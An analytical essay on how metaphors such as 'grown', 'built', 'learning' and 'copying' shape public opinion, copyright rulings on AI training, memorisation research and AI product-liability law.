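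People who had expected less rated the assistant more highly afterwards. In a separate study, though, people were keener to try a system when its metaphor suggested competence and warmth. A company may therefore attract customers with a flattering metaphor and then disappoint them. The result also suggests that a metaphor can set the standard by which people judge a system, as well as create an impression of it. Someone who has heard that models are "grown" might forgive a strange answer that would alarm someone who had heard they were engineered, though Khadpe's team didn't test this.

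Evidence on humanlike descriptions in general is mixed, and most of it suggests weak effects:

- In a survey of 954 people, participants compared humanlike and plain descriptions of fictitious systems and, overall, were no more likely to trust the humanlike ones.
- A German experiment with 862 people varied a news-style article about AI. An emphasis on progress increased trust, and machine-like wording increased it further.
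- Another experiment used texts about language models and recommendation systems, and found that humanlike wording made no substantial difference to readers' views of AI. A separate text about the dangers of AI did shift them.

The danger text in the last experiment makes the weak effect of humanlike wording harder to blame on the method. An experiment can miss an effect because its questions are too blunt or its readers aren't paying attention, but the same kind of experiment did detect a change when people read something with a different message.

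Two other experiments confirm that a short text can change opinions about AI policy. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports one of them, a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample that asked about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported AI more than those who read one presenting it as Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference by themselves but changed the effect of the texts.

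Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked 2,142 Americans directly about regulation. They announced their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result later. Messages about AI's environmental benefits reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidizing its adoption.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of saying the same thing in different words, because the wording in both also conveyed a claim about AI. A person who has just read that AI will help the environment has a reason to want fewer restrictions on it. To call AI "Pandora's box" is to use a metaphor, but also to claim that AI will release harms nobody can undo.

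### A campaign's message test

Advocacy groups also test messages, mainly to learn what works rather than why. The FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank that advises non-profits on communication, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023 to help people understand bias in AI and support policies against it. According to the methods supplement to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute tested 32 short messages and compared people who read each one with people who read nothing.

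None of the 32 messages describes AI as grown. The message closest to the engineering metaphor explains that people choose and clean the data, and design, program and adjust the AI. Two versions of this message lowered agreement, by about 4% and 6%, with the idea that AI doesn't need humans. That shift is modest, given that readers had just been told about the people involved.

The institute also tested the metaphor of an echo. One message said that AI results echo the biases of society, and agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was only 1.75% higher among its readers than among people who had read nothing. Another version added that powerful people have most of the control and that AI echoes their interests, and agreement was 6.5% higher. Only the second result was statistically significant. Both messages used the word "echo", so the added claim about power probably had more effect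 than the metaphor, though the experiment didn't test that claim without the metaphor.

The FrameWorks Institute recommends the echo metaphor and says it works best when combined with a message about power. This is weak evidence about metaphor, because when a combined message succeeds, we can't tell which part persuaded people. Campaigners don't need to know that, so the advice is still sensible for them. With 32 messages and several outcomes for each, some results would also pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

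The surveys also asked about policies, including whether citizens should be able to sue companies whose AI products cause harm. The published graphs show changes in beliefs about bias and human involvement, but not in support for any of these policies. A message can correct a belief without changing what people want the law to do, so the graphs don't show whether any of the messages would help pass a bill.

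### The missing test of "grown"

No published experiment or campaign message test appears to compare "grown" with "built", "trained" or "programmed" as a description of how AI is made. Developers, critics and a pope have used the growth metaphor to explain AI to the public, but nobody seems to have measured how people respond to it.

Such a test would not be hard to run. Participants could read accounts that differ only in the opening sentence. The rest would be the same literal description of how a company trained, tested and released a model, and what nobody can yet explain about it.

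| Group | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Literal | A company has made a new AI model. |
| Growth | A company has grown a new AI model, as a gardener grows a plant. |
| Engineering | A company has built a new AI model, as an engineer builds a machine. |

The metaphor comes first because of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's fifth experiment. Their objection to "problem" also applies here, because the literal sentence is shorter and duller than the other two. Researchers should first ask a separate group to rate how vivid, familiar and alarming each opening is, then revise the sentences until the ratings roughly match.

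Outside experiments, people usually hear "AI is grown, not built" without a careful paragraph about training. A second set of three groups could therefore read the opening sentence with no other information about how the model was made. If "grown" changed opinions only in this second set, the cause would be the information the word seems to convey rather than a framing effect.

All the groups would then read about the same accident and answer three sets of questions.

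- **Predictability:** how well the company could have foreseen the behaviour, and how well it could foresee the next failure.
- **Blame:** how much the company, the user and the AI each deserve, with "nobody" as a possible answer. This would show whether ordinary people see the responsibility gap that Matthias described.
- **Regulation:** support for specific rules, such as compulsory testing before release, liability without proof of carelessness, or a ban on certain models.

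Combining these measures into one score for "concern about AI" would be a mistake, because opposite changes could cancel out. Someone who hears "grown" might blame the company less, thinking it couldn't have known, but also want strict tests before anyone releases such a system. Reactions could also cancel out between people, if some thought of a harmless garden and others of an invasive weed.

The crime experiments had an advantage here, because all 28 people in the first survey agreed on what to do about a beast or a virus. People may not agree on what to do about a plant that grows badly, since they could prune it, pull it up, change the soil or wait. Researchers should ask people what they would do before running the main experiment. They should also publish which policies they count as fitting which metaphor before they collect any data, because the crime experiments led to an argument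 over which metaphor neighbourhood watch fits.

### How many people it would take

Suppose that 50% of people who read the literal version support compulsory testing, and that the growth metaphor would raise this to 56%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.44) / (0.56 − 0.50)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the metaphor has no effect. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the six-point shift if it is real. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the shift. The result is 7.84 × 0.4964 / 0.0036, or about 1,080 people per group.

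The three groups in the table would need about 3,240 people, and all six groups about 6,480. To test three separate outcomes without raising the overall risk of a false positive, the researchers could use a stricter threshold for each, which would take about 1,440 people per group. Detecting a three-point shift would take over 4,300 people per group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed.

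By this standard, most of the existing experiments are small. FrameWorks had about 225 people per message. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 13 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting smaller shifts. The largest Amsterdam experiment had only about 340 people for each of its three words.

A large test would be useful even if it found no difference between the groups. With 1,080 people in each group, the margin of error would be about four points either way. Researchers could then say that "grown" probably doesn't shift support for testing by more than four points among people who know the facts, which is more informative than "no significant effect".

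### Experts, time and rival metaphors

The people in these experiments were mainly students, paid online workers and members of survey panels. Legislators voting on an AI bill are also influenced by advisers, lobbyists, their party and often hours of testimony, and engineers already know how training works. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that a metaphor influences people only when they need it to understand a subject. Most people feel they understand crime, which might explain why "beast" had so little effect in Amsterdam. Far fewer understand how a chatbot produces an answer, so if the theory is right, "grown" could affect the public more than "beast" did, and hardly affect AI engineers at all. But this is only a theory, and experiments on laypeople can't settle how legislators or engineers would respond.

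The experiments also measure opinions within minutes of reading. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's online studies took five or six minutes. The effect could be gone by the next morning, or it could build up, because in their fourth experiment people chose to find out more about whatever fitted the metaphor they had read. Someone who thinks of models as plants might read about surprising behaviour, while someone who thinks of them as machines might read about safety standards. To find out which happens, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later, or show them the metaphor repeatedly over several months.

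Outside experiments, few people hear only one metaphor. Olah and Amodei use "grow" and "build" in the same conversation, and a newspaper may quote a critic who calls the model a collage. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing arguments about political issues and found that strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other. Competing metaphors may also offset each other, or the one people hear first may have more influence. An experimenter could test this by adding a group who read both "grown" and "built" and varying which came first.

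## Court cases on whether training is learning or copying

Judges have had to choose between two other descriptions of training, learning and copying, and they give their reasons in writing. Readers of a judgment can see where a comparison enters the argument and what the judge knew about the facts by then, but they can't tell how the judge would have ruled without the comparison.

Copyright law treats reading and copying differently. Anyone may read a library book and write something inspired by it, but a person who photocopies the whole book needs permission or a legal defense. In the United States the usual defense is fair use, which judges assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to find fair use if the copying is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material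 a new purpose or character.

### Collage tools and art inspectors

The artists who sued Stability AI and Midjourney in January 2023 called image generators "essentially sophisticated collage tools". In their complaint, which Maas quotes in his review for the Institute for Law & AI, they also said that the training data is "stored in the models as compressed copies". Some people on the other side compared the model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. That comparison doesn't rule out copying, because an inspector who recorded the colour of every square millimetre would have made a copy.

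"Collage tool" does fairly well under McDermott's G0034 test, because removing the metaphor leaves two claims that can be checked. One is that the weights contain the training pictures, and the other is that the model assembles its output from them. The first can't be true of most pictures. An early public version of Stable Diffusion, the model at issue, was a file of about four gigabytes, and its makers trained it on more than two billion images. That leaves about two bytes per image, enough to store two letters of text.

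But an average may not hold for every picture. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the pictures repeated most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and got the model to reproduce about a hundred of them almost exactly.

Judge William Orrick, who is hearing the artists' case in California, first told them to explain what they meant by compressed copies. In August 2024 he let the claim go ahead, reasoning that a model could contain a copy of a work even if it held the work as a mathematical representation. He left open whether the pictures were in the model, which the artists could now try to prove.

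The learning metaphor implies that the weights keep general patterns and not particular works, which measurements can test. It also suggests that developers may train on books without paying for each later use, since people may learn from books on those terms. Whether a company should have the same freedom as a reader depends on what the law ought to protect.

### Alsup's schoolchildren

In *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled on a suit against Anthropic by three authors, led by Andrea Bartz. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It used selections from both collections to train the models behind Claude. Alsup held that the training was fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated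 copies was not.

The authors themselves argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that a reader may have to pay to get a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge her each time she remembered it or drew on it in her own writing.

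Alsup returned to the comparison when he considered market harm. The authors predicted that training would lead to an explosion of works competing with theirs. He assumed they were right, but answered that their complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same result. In his view, the Copyright Act exists to encourage original works, not to protect authors from competition.

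He also assumed, as the authors claimed, that the finished models held compressed copies of their books. This didn't change the result, because the authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users any infringing copies, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. The learning and copying metaphors can be compatible, since Alsup assumed that the model contained copies but still compared training to education and ruled for the developer.

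### Chhabria's reply

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled on a similar suit against Meta in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, objected to Meta's use of their books to train its Llama models. Chhabria called Alsup's comparison an "inapt analogy", reasoning that teaching children to write is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought Agatha Christie's sales would probably survive such competition, but that it might keep the next Agatha Christie from ever being noticed.

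Later in the same order, however, Chhabria rejected the learning metaphor, which helped Meta. Law professors who supported the authors had argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose and the use was not transformative. Chhabria answered that people don't read by guessing a missing word, checking the guess and repeating this billions of times. He added that Meta was making a tool that anyone could use, whereas a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person.

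| Comparison | Who used it, and why | What the judge did with it | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a person to read and write | The authors suing Anthropic, to show that they could forbid training | Alsup accepted it but drew the opposite conclusion | Anthropic |
| Teaching schoolchildren to write | Alsup, to show that competition from new works doesn't count | He relied on it | Anthropic |
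| A human reading a book | Law professors supporting the authors, to show that Meta's purpose wasn't new | Chhabria rejected it | Meta |
| Teaching schoolchildren to write | Chhabria, quoting Alsup in order to disagree | He rejected it | Authors in general, though not the thirteen in his court |

The two judges gave similar literal accounts of how training works. Alsup described it as mapping statistical relationships between fragments of text, and Chhabria as learning statistical patterns in how people use words together. Researchers in the framing experiments worried that a metaphor might influence people by telling them something new. These judges had read expert evidence and still disagreed about whether teaching schoolchildren was a good comparison.

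### What decided the two cases

Meta won because the thirteen authors had almost no evidence of the harm that Chhabria feared. He rejected their main arguments, that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. He thought market dilution, in which a flood of AI-generated books takes sales from human-written ones, was a much more promising argument, but the authors hadn't mentioned it in their complaint. They briefly cited an expert who had described reports of such books on Amazon. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on sales of the authors' books shortly after the release of Llama 3.

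Chhabria listed the questions a better case would have had to answer: whether Llama can write such books or will soon be able to, whether they compete with a comic memoir by Sarah Silverman, how many sales they displace, and how much worse the flood of books is than it would have been if Meta had trained Llama without copyrighted books. The last question is the hardest, because the plaintiffs would have to compare Llama with a model that nobody has built. He admitted that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality".

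Evidence of market harm mattered much less in Anthropic's case. Alsup had already assumed that there would be an explosion of competing works, so proving it wouldn't have helped the authors. They lost on that point because he thought this kind of harm didn't count, citing his comparison to schoolchildren and a precedent about video games. Chhabria thought the precedent didn't apply, because the game makers in it hadn't benefited from the creative expression they copied. If Alsup had agreed with him, he would have had to weigh the harm he had assumed.

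The comparison therefore helped to justify a decision about which evidence mattered, but it may not have caused the ruling. Alsup may have decided first that copyright doesn't protect authors from this kind of competition and then looked for a vivid way to explain it. Comparing the two cases can't settle whether the metaphor affected the outcome, because the companies, the authors and the evidence all differed. The authors still lost in the case where the judge rejected the learning metaphor.

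Outside the courts, people mostly judged the schoolchildren analogy by its consequences. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls it "absurd", given the speed and scale at which AI works and its ability to memorise. The Authors Guild welcomed Chhabria's reply and complained that AI companies often compare training to teaching people. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) criticises Chhabria, arguing that AI has so far tended to help human creators more than replace them. If that is right, it is a better objection to the dilution theory than any classroom comparison, because it concerns the effect on the market.

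In May 2025, a month before either ruling, the US Copyright Office rejected the learning argument in a version of its report on generative AI training. It said that an educational purpose doesn't entitle a student to copy every book in a library. It also argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training starts from perfect copies and produces a system that works at superhuman speed. The Office thought market dilution should count in a fair use analysis, though it acknowledged that the question was new. Its report doesn't bind judges, and Alsup took a different view of market harm.

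The example of the student rebuts less of Alsup's ruling than it seems to, because Alsup also thought that a reader might have to pay for the book. He objected to Anthropic's pirated copies. In September 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over those copies, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 titles. The settlement therefore depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books, which neither metaphor describes.

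### How much of a book is in the weights

Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books, and Chhabria relied on tests of 50 tokens at a time. Neither had to decide how much of a book a model keeps. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

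The researchers took a 100-token passage from a book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

A model that meets that threshold, by getting the exact words once in a thousand attempts, is almost certainly not making a lucky guess, because it has to predict 50 tokens correctly in a row. If it gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Models do far worse on ordinary unfamiliar text. At Chinchilla's average loss of 1.94, the probability of a particular 50-token continuation would be e^(−1.94 × 50), or about 1 in 10⁴².

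Cooper and colleagues checked this by testing Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one of them, a novel, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion probability of being generated, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books. From one book they examined closely, it reproduced only widely repeated quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

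The next table shows how much of each of two books lies within passages a model can reproduce, at three levels of probability. The books are the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in the case against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 91% | 75% | 43% |
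| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, the figure for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B rises to about 96%. The developers trained all three models on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both titles. They therefore copied both books to train each model, but only some of the models kept much of *Harry Potter* and none kept much of *Sandman Slim*. Models tend to keep more of popular books, probably because people quote and repost them widely online.

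The team also gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue, using its own output as the next prompt. With a little help at the chapter breaks, it produced nearly the whole 304-page novel. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

These numbers don't fully support either side. A model that can reproduce a novel has stored more than general patterns, so "learning" is a misleading description of what happened to that book. But Cooper and colleagues found little memorisation of most of the books they tested, and on average Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sampled passages from Books3. "Compressed copies" is therefore misleading about *Sandman Slim*. Because both figures come from the same study of the same model, a developer's lawyer can cite the 0.6% and a lawyer for authors can cite the 96%.

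The figures are also lower bounds, because a longer prompt can extract more of the text. The model could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. This is relevant to what the weights contain, even though the model isn't a practical way to pirate the book, since a person who can supply 800 tokens at every point already has it.

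The study also complicates the evidence in the Meta case, where Chhabria relied on tests in which nobody could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Cooper's team also asked for only 50 tokens at a time, but by adding up the pieces they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. However, they tested models that simply continue a text, whereas Chhabria credited Meta's further training with preventing Llama from repeating such material. The plaintiffs' own expert had also testified that Llama couldn't reproduce any significant percentage of their books, so Chhabria had good reason to rule as he did.

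Commercial systems have more safeguards, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4% from GPT-4.1. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers had to deliberately bypass Claude's refusals, which few readers would do. Still, Alsup had said that the plaintiffs would have "a different case" if infringing text reached users, and this result shows that filters don't always prevent that.

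### Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights can be a copy, and seemed to give opposite answers. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular works and that their weights only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's output and concluded that they were too long and complex to match by chance. It held that the weights contained copies, even though they were stored as numbers, and that the German exception for analysing text and data didn't cover them.

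The Munich court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that appeared in its answers, because users needed only simple prompts to get them. Under that reasoning, a court could rule differently if someone had to work hard to extract a text. Cooper and colleagues similarly think the case against a developer is stronger if an ordinary question brings out the text, and that a person who tries thousands of prompts to get it should bear some of the responsibility.

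In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main complaint about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the model wasn't one because it had never stored the photographs. Like OpenAI's lawyers, she described the weights as the product of patterns that the model had learned.

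The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had seen ChatGPT reproduce the nine lyrics at issue. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it in the United Kingdom would have broken the law, not that the model contained its photographs. Smith therefore didn't have to decide what should happen if someone proved that a model had memorised a particular picture, as Carlini's team had done for about a hundred. We can also infer little about the power of the metaphor from her use of "learnt", because the parties did not dispute the fact that it summarised.

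Ahmed and colleagues note that the German ruling was under appeal by January 2026, and in England the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. The appeal courts could uphold both decisions without contradiction, because the German case concerned works that a model had reproduced in its output, while nobody in the English case claimed that the model contained copies of the works.

The comparison with a human learner fails most clearly after something is memorised. An actor can know every line of a play, and copyright law doesn't apply until she performs it. Nobody can duplicate her memory, but anyone with enough disk space can download Llama. If the weights contain *Harry Potter*, each download may distribute another copy of it, and Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded a million times. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work,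 so a thousand memorised books could cost a developer $150 million. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include the model.

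## Laws and regulators: treating AI as a product, a process or an organism

Legislators write their own definitions, so a description of how models are made can enter a statute more directly than a judge's reasoning. In this section, a link between a description and a rule is explicit if the legal text or its drafters cite the description as a reason for the rule. The link is plausible if the description came first and fits the rule, but the drafters could have chosen the same wording for other reasons. It is absent if the rule makes sense without the description and nobody is on record as relying on it.

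### Who wrote the rules

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and mostly applies to "AI systems". *Article 3* defines these as machine-based systems that infer, from the input they receive, "how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The other conditions are loose, since a system needs only some autonomy and may or may not adapt after release. The definition therefore relies on the word "infer" to distinguish AI from ordinary software.

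European laws open with recitals, numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12*, the definition of an AI system should leave out systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Amodei made the same contrast between a language model and a food delivery app. The AI Act therefore explicitly links whether it covers a program to how the program is made, using a literal statement about who wrote the rules rather than a plant metaphor.

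The legal boundary still doesn't match the one between "grown" and "built". Recital 12 also counts programs as AI if they reason from knowledge people have encoded. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example, so one of Feigenbaum's programs would count even though people typed in every rule. The guidelines exclude some systems that get their numbers from data, including linear regression when it serves as a traditional optimisation method. The one-weight program that turned 2 into 6 is a linear regression, so it would probably fall outside the Act even though nobody typed in 2.28.

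Lawyers noticed the problem when the Commission published its draft guidelines. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticizes the examples for lacking an obvious underlying logic and magnifying a contradiction in the recital. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. There is still a decent reason to define AI broadly, because someone wrongly refused a loan by a computer is no better off if a person wrote the rules.

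The guidelines mention organisms literally rather than as a metaphor for AI. Biological or organic systems count as "machine-based" if they provide computing capacity, so a computer made of living cells could be an AI system under European law.

Boucher (2021) blamed the Act's breadth on a metaphor. His paper for the European Parliament's research service, *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, appeared three months after the Commission proposed the law, which covered machine learning, expert systems and statistics. He called this "testament to the power of the AI metaphor in policy", because only the word "intelligence" linked such different tools. His explanation is plausible, but the law was also broad because hand-written systems can do harm.

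Boucher suggested that people talk less about AI in general and more about specific uses such as "machine learning diagnostic support". He also wanted to replace talk of a "race" between countries with talk of an "AI Olympics" or "moonshots", but none of these terms is a metaphor for how a model is made.

It isn't clear that legislators took his advice. He had warned that "trust" makes a machine sound human and can divert attention from the people responsible for it, but Article 1 of the final Act promotes "trustworthy" AI. He had also praised the draft for defining AI by technique, but the final definition replaced the list of techniques with the verb "infers", which also describes human reasoning.

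### What became of the foundation

"Foundation model" is the best example for tracing how a metaphor enters law, because its origin is known and several legislatures adopted it. Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself but supports many products, and because a badly laid foundation endangers whatever is built on it. At the launch, the computer scientist Jitendra Malik also used a building metaphor, objecting that the models were castles in the air with no foundation at all.

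Bommasani and colleagues linked the term to responsibility. They wrote that if companies adopted these models widely, the developers would bear "greater responsibilities of care" than developers of ordinary models, because their choices would affect so many people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines one reason for concern, that products sharing a model may all fail the same people.

In Brussels, the term "foundation models" solved a drafting problem. The Commission had organised its draft around each system's intended purpose, such as sorting job applications. When ChatGPT arrived, with no single purpose, policymakers had to fit it into the law, as Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* recounts. Member state governments preferred the term "general purpose AI systems". According to *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture urged the EU to use "foundation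 models" because AI researchers already understood it. The Parliament adopted that term in June 2023, but the final Act uses "general-purpose AI models", as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* notes.

| Text | Name | How people train it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2021 | Foundation model | "on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" | People can adapt it to "a wide range of downstream tasks" |
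| European Parliament's position, 2023 | Foundation model | "on broad data at scale" | "designed for generality of output"; adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | for example, on much data "using self-supervision at scale" | "displays significant generality"; competent at "a wide range of distinct tasks" |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Foundation model | on "a broad data set" | "designed for generality of output"; adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" |

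Self-supervision means that the training data supply their own answers, as when a model predicts the next word of an existing text. European law took the phrase "self-supervision at scale" almost unchanged from a research paper's literal description of how models are trained, but dropped the paper's metaphor of a "foundation" model. California law kept the metaphor.

The Parliament also described a model as "designed for" generality, whereas the final Act describes one that "displays" it. "Displays" suits the technical facts better. Experts had advised the EU to define these models by what they can do, mainly because size and training methods keep changing, so it is plausible but unproven that the growth account influenced the wording.

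The "foundation" metaphor probably made it easier to place duties on the company that trains the model, as well as those that build products with it. Maas's catalogue associates the term with developers' liability for this reason. The Parliament's 2023 text would have made developers meet standards of predictability, interpretability and corrigibility (openness to correction). These are close to the three abilities that people confuse when they argue about "grown" and "built". But even without the metaphor, ChatGPT had given legislators a strong reason to regulate OpenAI directly.

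A rule about computation depends more directly on how developers make a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token. For the larger Olmo model, with 32 billion weights and about 5.7 trillion tokens before post-training, that gives

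6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

or about a ninth of the threshold. Legislators used the size of the training run as a stand-in because nobody can read a model's abilities off its design. California set its own threshold at 10²⁶. A farmer who had to report any field above a certain size would recognise this kind of rule, but so would the owner of a large boiler.

### Products and their defects

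Calling AI a product gives people it harms a familiar set of legal claims. If one kettle leaves the factory without a rivet, it has a manufacturing defect because it differs from its design. If every kettle of that model tips over too easily, the design is defective, and US courts often require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn buyers about a danger they couldn't see.

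Every intact copy of a model has the same weights, so a lawyer will rarely find a copy with a manufacturing defect. Most claims will concern design or warnings. Even though nobody designed the weights, a court can ask whether the company should have chosen different data, rewards, filters or age checks. Proving that other training data would have prevented the harm may require training another model. An expert with access to a saved copy of the weights could instead resume training from there with only one thing changed.

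The lawyers in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* mostly avoided this difficulty by suing over the app. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, argued that the company had designed the app defectively, in part by failing to check users' ages. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

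Conway's ruling explicitly depended on the idea of a product. It didn't depend on whether engineers had built or grown the underlying model, because a company can add an age check either way. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Another US legal question, whether Section 230 protects chatbot makers, does depend on how a chatbot produces its answers. The 1996 law protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises Maas's view that courts may protect a chatbot's maker if they compare it to a search engine, but not if they regard it as creating content. The most popular answer in the Searchlight Institute's poll, that AI looks up the exact answer in a database, would therefore favour the companies, but it is wrong. A model composes text that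 nobody posted, which helps the victims' case. In a 2023 hearing on a case against Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond what the law protects, though his remark is not binding.

European legislators dealt with opaque software more directly in the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. National governments have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into their own laws, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

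A recital says that a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is the clearest link between an account of how AI comes about and a rule on who pays. Matthias thought the manufacturer would be free of responsibility because a learning machine does things its maker never specified. The drafters accepted that premise but concluded the opposite. If the office lift in his example learned a pattern that injured a passenger, its maker couldn't escape liability by saying that the lift had learned it by itself. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the executive who missed his meeting would get no compensation under it.

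The clause on learning fits that lift better than it fits most chatbots, whose weights usually stay fixed between updates. Other parts of the directive matter more for chatbots, and under one of them a system's opacity can help the victim. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts it.

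A manufacturer can still escape liability in many countries by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Because this defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, a developer couldn't rely on it by saying "we grew it, and nobody can explain it" if an ordinary test would have exposed the behaviour.

US courts disagree about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the matter by classifying AI systems as products and letting victims sue the developers in federal court. Two weeks earlier, Garcia and other parents had told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley what had happened to their children. Their testimony is more likely to have prompted the bill than any theory of how models are made.

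California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In California, the law would defeat Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system", so arguing that a model was grown rather than engineered would not help its developer.

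The law no longer lets a developer argue that the model acted by itself, but it still allows other defences, including the argument that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. Describing a model as "grown" suits this defence. Whether the argument succeeds should depend on what earlier tests and incidents had shown.

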